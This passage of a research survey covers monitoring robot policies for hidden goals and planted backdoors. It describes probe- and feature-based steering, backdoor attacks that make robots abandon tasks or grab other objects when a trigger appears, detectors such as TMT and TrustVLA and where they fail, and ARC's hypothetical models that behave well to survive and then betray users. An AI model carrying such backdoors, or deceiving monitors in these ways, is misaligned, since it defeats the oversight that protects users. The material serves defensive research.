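When the researchers drew the probes' predictions on the board, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and several often grew at once. In some levels, the network started with an obvious but blocked route and replaced it with a longer one. In others, it changed which target a box would go to.

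These were selected examples, so the researchers also measured how the plans developed. They made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra updates. The probes' predictions of the agent's later moves improved during the wait, although the board had not changed.

Finally, they edited the plans. To make the network represent answer *k* for a square, they added the probe's own weights for that answer to the square's activity *g*:

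*g*′ = *g* + *w*<sub>*k*</sub>

They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. At each step, they added the "never" direction to squares on the short route. They also added an arrow at the start of the long route until the agent had followed it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates for 200 levels of each type, with random directions of similar size as a control.

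| What the researchers edited | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, using the probe's directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, using random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, using the probe's directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, using random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The edits did more than disrupt the agent, because the researchers marked only a few squares of the new route and the network filled in the rest and completed the level. The random edits did much worse on average, but their results varied widely between sets of random directions, so some sets must have worked fairly often. The 200 levels of each type were also rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

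Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. Copies whose plans were easier to read gained more from extra time before moving, which is further evidence that the network used that time to plan.

A monitor with these probes could read which target the agent planned to push a box to before the agent touched the box. But Sokoban is unusually easy to study, because the researchers knew the rules and could guess what a plan would contain, and because the network's activity is laid out like the board. The edits changed only the routes that the agent and the boxes took. The boxes still ended up on the targets, so the experiment did not give the agent a different final goal.

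### Steering a robot's movements

In robots, interventions have been most successful at changing how the arm moves. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) studied individual neurons, each of which adds a fixed pattern to the network's activity. They compared each pattern with the model's vocabulary to find the words it matched best, then held groups of neurons associated with words such as "slow" or "up" at a fixed value.

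In simulation, OpenVLA's arm moved about 28% farther on average when the "fast" neurons were kept active than when the "slow" ones were. Häon and colleagues also tested π0-FAST, a version of π0, on a real arm that carried soft toys. The "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons produced the slowest commands, but the "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unedited commands while the computer recorded what the edited policy would have done. None of these edits was meant to change which toy the arm picked up.

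Ahmed and colleagues tested their named features by holding them at a high value. For 12 of 14 features associated with movements in OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Random changes had little effect.

π0.5 gave a stranger result. A feature that was active before movements in one direction made those movements rarer when the researchers held it on. Their share fell from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% when the researchers held random features on instead. Probes trained to predict the same movement had the same problem. The name predicted the movement correctly, but anyone who tried to control the arm with the feature would have sent it the wrong way.

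Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, instead switched off features whose activity changed at key moments, such as a grasp or a release. Switching off one such feature at a time lowered OpenVLA's average success rate from 68.0% to 48.8%, while switching off random features made no real difference. In π0.5, switching off single features in the vision-language backbone had little effect, but switching off a selected feature in the action expert cut the success rate from 96.4% to between 0% and 15.2%.

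These features were important, but probably not because they represented goals. Switching off a feature selected for one task reduced performance on other tasks almost as much, so Jin and colleagues suggest that many of the features belong to mechanisms the tasks share. One of the features that most clearly changed the robot's behaviour came from the random sample. Amplifying it made π0.5 lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher, and the robot still completed all 30 trials.

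Jin and colleagues also found that an autoencoder can miss something essential. In one layer of OpenVLA, the autoencoder's features accounted for 99.9% of the variation in activity, but the policy never succeeded when the researchers replaced the activity with the autoencoder's approximation. The remaining 0.1% evidently contained something the robot needed, and it could also contain information about a goal.

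### Changing what the robot reaches for

A few experiments have changed which object or place a robot arm goes to. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes two by other groups. Swann and colleagues used features of π0.5 to influence which object a real robot chose when it had no instruction. Buurmeijer and colleagues changed which object π0.5 grasped, using a controller built on linear probes. In a test on a real arm, Jin and colleagues kept the gripper farther from the chips it was supposed to approach by suppressing certain features, but they could not reliably send it to the other colour.

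Grant and colleagues made a much larger change. They recorded the activity in two late layers of π0.5's action expert during one task, then substituted that recording at every step while the policy did a different task in a different scene. Excluding near-ties, the robot's commands matched the recorded task better than the requested one 99.6% of the time over 1,968 simulated episodes. The effect was weaker in other policies, at 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA.

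They repeated the experiment on a real arm with two tasks, stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. With the block-stacking activity inserted, the arm tried to stack the blocks in all 26 trials, although the instruction was to move the toy. With the toy activity inserted and the instruction to stack blocks, it went for the toy in 18 of 26 trials. Without inserted activity it never switched tasks, and with random activity of the same size it switched once in 48 trials.

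The inserted activity drove the arm's action, but it represented a place in the workspace, not the goal an observer would have inferred from a successful trial, such as "put the toy in the bowl". The researchers tested this by moving the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper there, on empty air or on whatever else was in that spot.

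The backbone may hold something closer to a goal. When Grant and colleagues removed the instruction and edited the backbone's activity at the positions where the words would have been, four of the five VLAs resumed the right task. Random edits and edits taken from the wrong task didn't have this effect. So the information at those positions can select a task, at least when there is no written instruction.

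### Encoded but not followed

Jiang and colleagues found that robots usually took a scene's familiar object when the instruction named another. They also looked for signs of the requested object in the internal activity of two of the policies they tested, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. For each combination of scene and requested object, they averaged the activity over the instruction's words. Ten simulated scenes with six possible objects each gave 60 combinations, and six real scenes gave another 36.

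On held-out examples, the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly. But the policies rarely went for that object, so a monitor that displayed the probe's output as the robot's goal would have been wrong in about 87% of π0.5's simulated trials and 99% of GR00T's.

The high accuracy is not very surprising, because the probe reads the activity at the instruction's own words, which include the object's name. The probe would fail only if the network had erased that name. The result rules out the explanation that the policy no longer represented the request, but it gives no reason to think the policy had adopted the request as its goal.

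Jiang and colleagues also used the network's attention weights to estimate how much each kind of input contributed to the action. The instruction accounted for 26% to 28% of the total in π0.5's simulated LIBERO tasks and 9.7% on the real robot. Most of the rest came from cameras and readings of the robot's own position. In one example, they changed "tomato sauce" to "BBQ sauce" in the instruction. The attention from the new words still fell mainly on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked up the tomato sauce with either instruction.

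The final stage of training seems to contribute to the problem. Before that stage, the activity at the instruction's words varied mainly with the requested object. Afterwards, it varied more with the scene, although a probe could still recover the object. Jiang and colleagues did not edit any of this activity, and they say their measurements do not establish what causes the failure.

Grant and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their probes identified with over 99% accuracy which kind of instruction each VLA had received, even when the instruction hardly affected its behaviour. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes. They conclude that these policies rely on the instruction mainly when the scene leaves the task unclear. This would explain why editing the internal activity produced by the instruction can restore a missing task, while naming a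 different object in a familiar scene often has no effect.

### What a monitor can learn from a probe

To train their probes, Bush and colleagues labelled each Sokoban square with what the agent later did, while Jiang and colleagues labelled each example with what the user had asked for. A probe for a robot's intended grasp should be trained to predict which object the gripper eventually closes on. A monitor could then compare the probe's prediction with the instruction and warn the user before the arm reaches the object.

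Even with these labels, the probe might learn to recognise the scene instead of the policy's choice. GR00T nearly always went for the scene's original object, so a probe that recognised only the scene would predict the target correctly in 96.5% of the simulated trials. To tell the two apart, researchers would need many trials in which the robot chose different objects in the same scene. They would then have to edit the policy's internal activity to see whether the choice changed.

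A hidden goal is harder still to find, because the monitor's designers don't know which label to use. If they suspect that the kitchen robot's goal is to put the mug on the shelf, they can train a probe on rollouts where it does this and rollouts where it doesn't. But if the behaviour depends on a trigger they have never seen, they have no positive examples, and a probe for the tins, however accurate, only gives them information about the tins.

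A sparse autoencoder seems better suited to this problem because it doesn't need labels. It could learn a feature for the mug's destination even if nobody thought to look for one. However, it learns only from the activity in its training recordings, so it may have no feature for a goal that was never active in them. Someone also has to notice the feature among thousands. Ahmed and colleagues' autoencoder for OpenVLA has 16,384 features, four times the number of values in the layer. Their monitor uses only features that match a concept on their list, so it would leave out a feature for the mug's destination if that concept weren't listed.

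Another approach is to build a policy that represents its purpose in a designated place. In *Act with Intent*, Lee, Mo and Han (2026) used a vision-language model to interpret the purpose of short segments of robot demonstrations. They then trained the policy to reproduce that interpretation in one of its middle layers, as an "intent" state that the rest of the action network could use. On one simulated benchmark, this raised GR00T N1.7's success rate from 64.3% to 84.7%.

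The robot succeeded 84.5% of the time when Lee and colleagues inserted the intent for the same task, 45.2% when they inserted another task's intent and 1.0% when they inserted noise, so the policy does use the intent state. It probably still succeeded so often with the wrong intent because the action network also has direct access to the images and the instruction. A hidden goal could therefore influence the robot's movement without ever appearing in the intent state. The vision-language model was also given the instruction when it interpreted each demonstration, so it might describe an unwanted movement as part of the assigned task.

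### Turning activity into words

Researchers have begun to translate parts of a robot policy's internal workings into text. Häon and colleagues' word lists are a simple version of this. They describe what a neuron tends to promote, but not what the policy is doing at a given moment.

Ahmed and colleagues also produce a written explanation of each failed attempt. Their system records when each named feature was active, and a small language model turns this record into a short note. Suppose the gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. If the feature for "gripper closing next" was active while the one for "gripper near bowl" was not, the language model can write that the policy decided to close too early. Someone watching the arm could not tell whether the policy had decided to close too early or had misjudged the bowl's position.

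The notes were mostly faithful to the record. On OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about things like the grasp and the motion agreed with the record. But the notes gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, about as often as a fixed rule applied to the same record. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to gaps in their list of concepts. The language model never receives the policy's internal activity, and its prompt forbids mentioning any concept not on the list, so it could not report an unlisted goal in a note.

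A more direct method would train a language model to take a policy's activity as input and answer questions about it. No published work appears to test this on a robot policy. The method could help most with the missing-label problem, because an investigator could ask "where will the mug end up?" or "what happens after the tins are packed?" without training a new probe for each question. An answer might also mention an outcome nobody had suspected.

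Such a translator would have to learn from examples with known answers, most of which would come from ordinary tasks. It might then detect the instruction or the scene in the activity and describe the task that usually goes with it. Jiang and colleagues' results are a reason to watch for this mistake. To test an answer such as "the robot is going to put the mug on the shelf", the investigator could suppress the activity behind it and see whether the robot still packed the tins but left the mug on the counter.

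## Detecting when a planted goal becomes active

A backdoor detector learns a policy's normal activity from ordinary rollouts alone and raises an alarm when that activity changes, whatever it changes to. Unlike a probe for a hidden goal, it needs no recordings of the policy pursuing that goal.

Such a detector doesn't have to search for the trigger either. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, expects it to be far easier to recognise a trigger in an input that contains it than to find a backdoor in a model "at rest". If the trigger is a blue mug that the test kitchen lacked, a monitor in the user's kitchen can still react when one appears.

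### Modelling normal activity

*TMT* presents a detector of the same name for VLAs. The method trains two small networks on the suspect policy's internal activity, recorded while the policy runs without the trigger. It needs no triggered examples or clean copy of the policy. A rollout counts as benign if the trigger is absent, even if the robot fails its task.

One network, the token model, checks the policy's input. A VLA converts its images and instruction into tokens, each a list of numbers, before its main network processes them. The developers mix a block of benign tokens *X* with random noise *ε*:

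*Z* = (1 − *t*)*X* + *tε*

The token model learns to predict *ε* − *X* from the mixture, with the average of the previous query's tokens as context. This is flow matching, the method many policies use to generate movements, with the data and noise ends swapped. At *t* = 0 the mixture is just *X* and carries no information about the noise, which averages zero, so the best prediction is −*X*. The anomaly score is therefore the average squared difference between the prediction and −*X*.

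Suppose one number in a token is 2.0 and the model predicts 1.9. The squared error is 0.01. If a trigger pushes the number to 5.0, a value rare in the training data, the model might predict 3.5, and the squared error rises to 2.25.

The other network, the layer model, checks how the activity changes as it passes through the policy. If *H*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the activity at layer ℓ, the normalised change to the next layer is

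Δ<sub>ℓ</sub> = (*H*<sub>ℓ+1</sub> − *H*<sub>ℓ</sub>) / *σ*<sub>ℓ</sub>

where *σ*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the usual size of the change at that layer. The layer model learns to predict Δ<sub>ℓ</sub> from *H*<sub>ℓ</sub>. Its score averages the squared errors for only the worst-predicted tokens, because a small trigger may affect just a few of them.

Both thresholds come from benign rollouts. For the token model, the developers record the highest score in each rollout, take the 99th percentile of these scores and add a margin based on their spread. For the layer model, they calculate how often benign rollouts reach a score as high as the current one, and set a minimum frequency as the cutoff. TMT checks both scores at every query and raises an alarm if either crosses its threshold.

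The layer model monitors only one pair of adjacent layers, which TMT chooses after a first incident. While the policy performs tasks from the detector's training set, TMT counts a rollout as an incident if the token model flags it and the changes between layers are also abnormal. From then on, the layer model monitors the pair that deviated most in that rollout. Nobody checks whether a trigger was present, so a false alarm could make TMT choose the wrong pair.

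### Masking part of the image

TrustVLA, the defence by Fu and colleagues, also learns what is normal from the policy's own clean rollouts, but it then tries to find the part of the image that caused the change. It converts the activity of each token at each layer into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary. The total strength of these scores, *E*, serves as a measure of accumulated evidence, and the corresponding uncertainty is

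*u* = *V* / (*E* + 2*V*)

where *V* is the number of words in the vocabulary. In clean rollouts, *u* varies from one part of the image to another. Under both backdoors that Fu and colleagues studied, it became nearly uniform in the late layers. TrustVLA's alarm score combines unusually low uncertainty, unusually strong evidence and an unusual spread of uncertainty in the first layer.

When the score crosses its threshold, TrustVLA finds the image patches that receive much more attention in the late layers than in the network as a whole. It groups them into regions of at most 16 of the image's 256 patches, then masks one region at a time and recomputes the score. Suppose the threshold is 3 and the current score is 8. If masking a tin lowers the score to 7.5 and masking a white square on the table lowers it to 1.2, TrustVLA selects the square. It paints over the square to match its surroundings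 and gives the policy the repaired image. If masking a region never brings the score below the threshold, the intended response is to stop the robot.

An earlier defence in *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also masks suspicious patches and reconstructs the image. It selects patches that have unusual internal features and receive unusual attention, but it doesn't test whether removing them returns the policy to normal. That test seems to help, since the robot completed an average of 74.0% of triggered episodes when Fu and colleagues chose regions by attention alone, compared with 88.4% when they used the full search.

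In simulation, TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 rollouts with the BadVLA trigger and all 2,000 with the INFUSE trigger. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean rollouts of each policy. With repaired images, success under the triggers rose from zero to between 84.0% and 97.6%, depending on the backdoor and the set of tasks. On a real arm with the BadVLA backdoor, the trigger cut success to 1 of 30 attempts on each of two tasks. TrustVLA raised successes to 15 of 30 on one task and 24 of 30 on the other, close to the policy's 17 and 28 without the trigger.

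Fu and colleagues claim recovery only for triggers that occupy a small part of the image. A colour filter covers the whole scene, so there is no small region to remove, and painting over an object the robot needs would spoil the task. DropVLA's trigger also includes the word "carefully", which no change to the image can remove.

### Disruption and redirection

BadVLA makes the robot abandon its task, whereas GoBA makes it carry off a different object. The *TMT* experiments compared detectors on both, using OpenVLA-OFT on ten long simulated tasks. In one comparison, the detectors learned from benign rollouts of three tasks and then monitored the other seven. In another, they learned from benign rollouts of all ten. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing triggered rollouts from benign ones.

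| Detector | BadVLA, unfamiliar tasks | GoBA, unfamiliar tasks | GoBA, all tasks familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.033 | 0.336 | 0.731 |
| RND | 0.448 | 0.189 | 0.972 |
| LogpZO | 0.503 | 0.138 | 0.985 |
| FIPER | 0.000 | 0.297 | 0.976 |
| ReDiffuser | 1.000 | 0.626 | 0.979 |
| TrustVLA | 1.000 | 0.268 | 0.325 |
| TMT | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

The five detectors listed above TrustVLA are general anomaly or failure detectors that the researchers adapted for this purpose. RND is the two-network novelty measure that FIPER uses, applied here only to the robot's own state.

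On unfamiliar tasks, ReDiffuser and TrustVLA perfectly separated triggered from benign BadVLA rollouts. Against GoBA, the general detectors had AUCs between 0.138 and 0.626. TMT had an AUC of 0.983, catching 83.4% of the triggered rollouts and flagging 8.6% of the benign ones.

An AUC below 0.5 means benign rollouts usually scored higher than triggered ones. For most of these detectors, the unfamiliar task evidently raised the score more than the backdoor did. FIPER's AUC of 0.000 against BadVLA means every triggered rollout scored lower than every benign one. Reversing its scores would have produced a perfect detector, but nobody could have known to do that without triggered examples.

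A high AUC also doesn't guarantee a useful threshold. STRIP, which changes the input slightly and measures how much the policy's predictions vary, had an AUC of 0.940 against GoBA on unfamiliar tasks but caught only 4% of the triggered rollouts. TMT's AUC against DropVLA rounded to 1.000, but it missed more than a quarter of the triggered rollouts.

The general detectors did much better when they had benign data from every task (last column), with four of the five reaching AUCs above 0.97 against GoBA. RND caught 85.8% of triggered rollouts with 3.4% false alarms, compared with 95.4% and 0.6% for TMT. The general detectors could therefore detect the redirected goal, but had difficulty telling it apart from a legitimate new task.

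Even on unfamiliar tasks, the gap between TMT and other detectors depends on the policy. With π0.5 in simulation, FIPER caught 86.7% of GoBA rollouts and TMT caught 87.7%, but FIPER raised false alarms in 8% of benign rollouts and TMT raised none. With another policy, VLA-Adapter, ReDiffuser's AUC was slightly higher than TMT's.

On a real arm, RND and TMT both learned from two pick-and-place tasks and then caught every GoBA rollout on two others, with no false alarms. RND received only the robot's state, so it couldn't have reacted to the eggplant that served as the trigger. The movement toward the knife must have been unusual enough to set off the alarm by itself. The new tasks may also have closely resembled the training tasks, and 30 rollouts per task are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

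TMT's advantage on unfamiliar tasks comes almost entirely from the layer model. Used alone, the layer model caught 83.4% of GoBA rollouts on unfamiliar tasks, while the token model caught only 0.57%, down from 95.4% on familiar tasks. However, TMT had used an earlier incident on a familiar task to choose which layers to watch, whereas the general detectors had learned only from benign rollouts. If a user's robot first encountered the trigger during an unfamiliar task, TMT would not yet have chosen its layers and would probably miss it.

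When TMT did detect GoBA on unfamiliar tasks, it raised the alarm an average of 0.28 queries after the trigger appeared. The arm could hardly have moved by then, so TMT must have been responding to the trigger's effect inside the policy. It therefore raises the alarm much earlier than any method that infers the goal from the arm's path, but the alarm contains no information about where the arm is going.

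### How many alarms are real

Suppose one rollout in a thousand contains the trigger, and a fleet of robots performs 100,000 rollouts on unfamiliar tasks. At its measured rates, TMT would catch 83 of the 100 triggered rollouts and raise about 8,560 false alarms in the other 99,900, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. On familiar tasks, where it detects 95.4% of triggered rollouts and raises false alarms on 0.6% of the others, about 14% of its alarms would be real.

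One in a thousand is only an illustration, since nobody knows how often triggers appear in use. If a policy has no backdoor, every alarm is false.

TMT would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%, or one benign rollout in 1,200, for half of its alarms on unfamiliar tasks to be real. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector meets this standard would take roughly 3,600 benign rollouts without a false alarm, or 120 hours at two minutes each. TrustVLA raised no false alarms in 2,000 rollouts, but its true rate could still be 0.15%. At that rate, about 40% of its alarms for BadVLA would be real.

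If errors were independent, a second TMT alarm on a repeated rollout would raise the probability of a real trigger from 1% to about 9%. The increase is probably smaller, because an unfamiliar task that caused one false alarm is still unfamiliar on the next attempt.

### Responding to an alarm

At the 1% figure, each real alarm comes with about 103 false ones. Abandoning the task at every alarm makes sense only if the benefit of stopping one triggered rollout outweighs the harm of about 103 needless interruptions. That could be true for a robot handling knives near people, but it is unlikely for one that puts tins in baskets.

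*RESCUE* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to evaluate monitors. It returns a simulator to points along a rollout and tries different responses from the same state, such as continuing, attempting a recovery, or stopping and resetting. Even a detector that accurately separates good rollouts from bad ones can be a poor guide to action if its alarms come too late for a recovery or interrupt attempts that would have succeeded. *RESCUE* also uses ordinary logs to calculate the false-alarm rate at which stopping and resetting becomes no better than never intervening.

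A short pause is less disruptive than a reset. *Tripwire* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent writes checks for a robot policy. When a check fires, the system immediately stops the policy and discards the rest of its action chunk. Without that step, a robot like the one running π0.7 could carry out up to half a second of movement from a chunk produced while the trigger was present.

During the pause, a slower system can examine the scene. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), a fast detector alerts a language model, which determines whether the anomaly is dangerous while the robot follows a path that keeps all its recovery options open. After a TMT alarm, a vision-language model could compare the arm's movement with the instruction. Under GoBA, it might detect the arm approaching an object that nobody had mentioned, but only after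 the arm had moved far enough to make the target clear.

Stopping safely also depends on what the robot is doing. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) uses the example of a robot carrying a mug. The robot may be able to set the mug down, but only if there is a suitable surface and a clear path to it.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes four fallbacks, in order: stop, back up to the last acceptable state, plan again, and call a person. After a backdoor alarm, backing up may leave the trigger in view, and planning again with the same policy can reactivate the backdoor. The proposal also requires developers to report how often the robot falls back, since a robot that constantly stops is safe but useless. At TMT's false-alarm rate on unfamiliar tasks, a robot doing 50 such tasks a day would stop needlessly about four times.

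All these checks have to fit between queries, which are 0.3 to 0.5 seconds apart on most robots running π0.7. TMT's token model takes 3.35 milliseconds per query. TrustVLA's routine check averaged 6 to 21 milliseconds, on top of about 105 milliseconds for the policy. Its search for a trigger ran at only 3% to 8% of queries in triggered rollouts, but the averages imply that each search took roughly 0.4 seconds, so a robot would have to slow down or pause during the search. STRIP needs several runs of the policy for each observation, which was too slow for the real arm in the TMT experiments.

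### Removing the backdoor

After a confirmed alarm, developers will want to repair the policy. Further training on clean data may not be enough, as INFUSE showed. In one set of tests on vision-language models, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that after such training, attacks still succeeded more than 83% of the time for five of six backdoors. Cutting out suspicious parts of the network can be worse, because it can leave the policy unable to do its normal tasks. When Fu and colleagues tried this on a policy with the INFUSE backdoor, the policy failed all 500 clean episodes in one set of tasks.

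The *TMT* researchers instead retrain the policy on its own good behaviour. They make two copies, a frozen teacher and a student. The teacher chooses actions from observations without the trigger, and the researchers execute those actions both in the clean scene and in an identical scene with the trigger. This gives pairs of matching observations, *o* without the trigger and *õ* with it. The student then learns to minimise

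‖*π*<sub>student</sub>(*o*) − *π*<sub>teacher</sub>(*o*)‖² + ‖*π*<sub>student</sub>(*õ*) − *π*<sub>teacher</sub>(*o*)‖²

The left-hand term preserves the policy's ordinary skills. The right-hand term trains it to act as if the trigger were absent.

With the triggers present, success at the original tasks rose from almost zero to 92.2% for BadVLA, 94.8% for GoBA and 95.5% for DropVLA. Success without the triggers changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

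The method requires the trigger, so it can't clean a policy as a precaution. It also gives no assurance about other triggers in the same policy. A detector could help by recording the scene that caused the alarm, and TrustVLA's search might isolate the trigger. For anomalies in general, ARC similarly suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case, but adds that this may be inadequate where even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic.

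The method in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models* removes directions in the model's weights that a backdoor has taken over. It needs only 64 clean samples and no trigger, and it worked against all the attacks tested. The tests covered models that describe images and answer questions about them, so they don't show whether a robot would keep its motor skills.

### When there is no switch to detect

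Some backdoors may be impossible to detect in practice. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a game in which an attacker changes a function's behaviour on a randomly chosen trigger and leaves it the same on almost all other inputs. The defender must recognise the trigger when it arrives. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient defence works for every function that a reasonably small circuit can compute. This is a worst-case result, so a trained robot policy may be easier to defend, and defence is possible for simpler classes of functions.

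These detectors can miss a goal that is always active because they treat a policy's habits as normal. If the kitchen robot carries the mug to the shelf after every task, there is no change for TMT or TrustVLA to detect, and the teacher in the retraining method would pass the habit on to the student.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) explicitly assumes that the defender has a trusted set of examples on which the model is known to behave normally, and this set defines normal behavior. For a robot policy that might have a hidden goal, someone would first have to establish that its ordinary rollouts can be trusted.

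ARC hopes that anomaly detection could expose an AI system that behaves well in training only for strategic reasons. Its example is a model that predicts videos accurately in order to survive, then gives false predictions once these serve its real aim. Both behaviours involve the same parts of the network, but during training the predictions vary with the model's beliefs about the videos, whereas later they vary with its strategy. A good enough detector might distinguish these causes.

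A former ARC researcher doubts this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. A model that always seeks power behaves well when that helps it gain power and betrays its users when betrayal helps more, so both behaviours happen for the same "usual reason". Defining the usual reason more narrowly would catch the betrayal but also flag harmless behaviour in new situations, much as the robot detectors raised false alarms on unfamiliar tasks. The reference data may also contain small unwanted acts that nobody noticed.

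The post also considers comparing the robot's policy with a slower system that people already trust. For the kitchen robot, this could be a hand-written controller that packs tins correctly but takes ten minutes. A difference between the two could reveal a goal that was active from the start. The researcher is pessimistic about matching up the internal workings of two such different systems, so the comparison would have to use their behaviour. Two systems without hidden goals may still put a tin down in different places, so someone would have to decide which differences matter. That person would notice the mug on the shelf only if they had thought to record where the mugs ended up.
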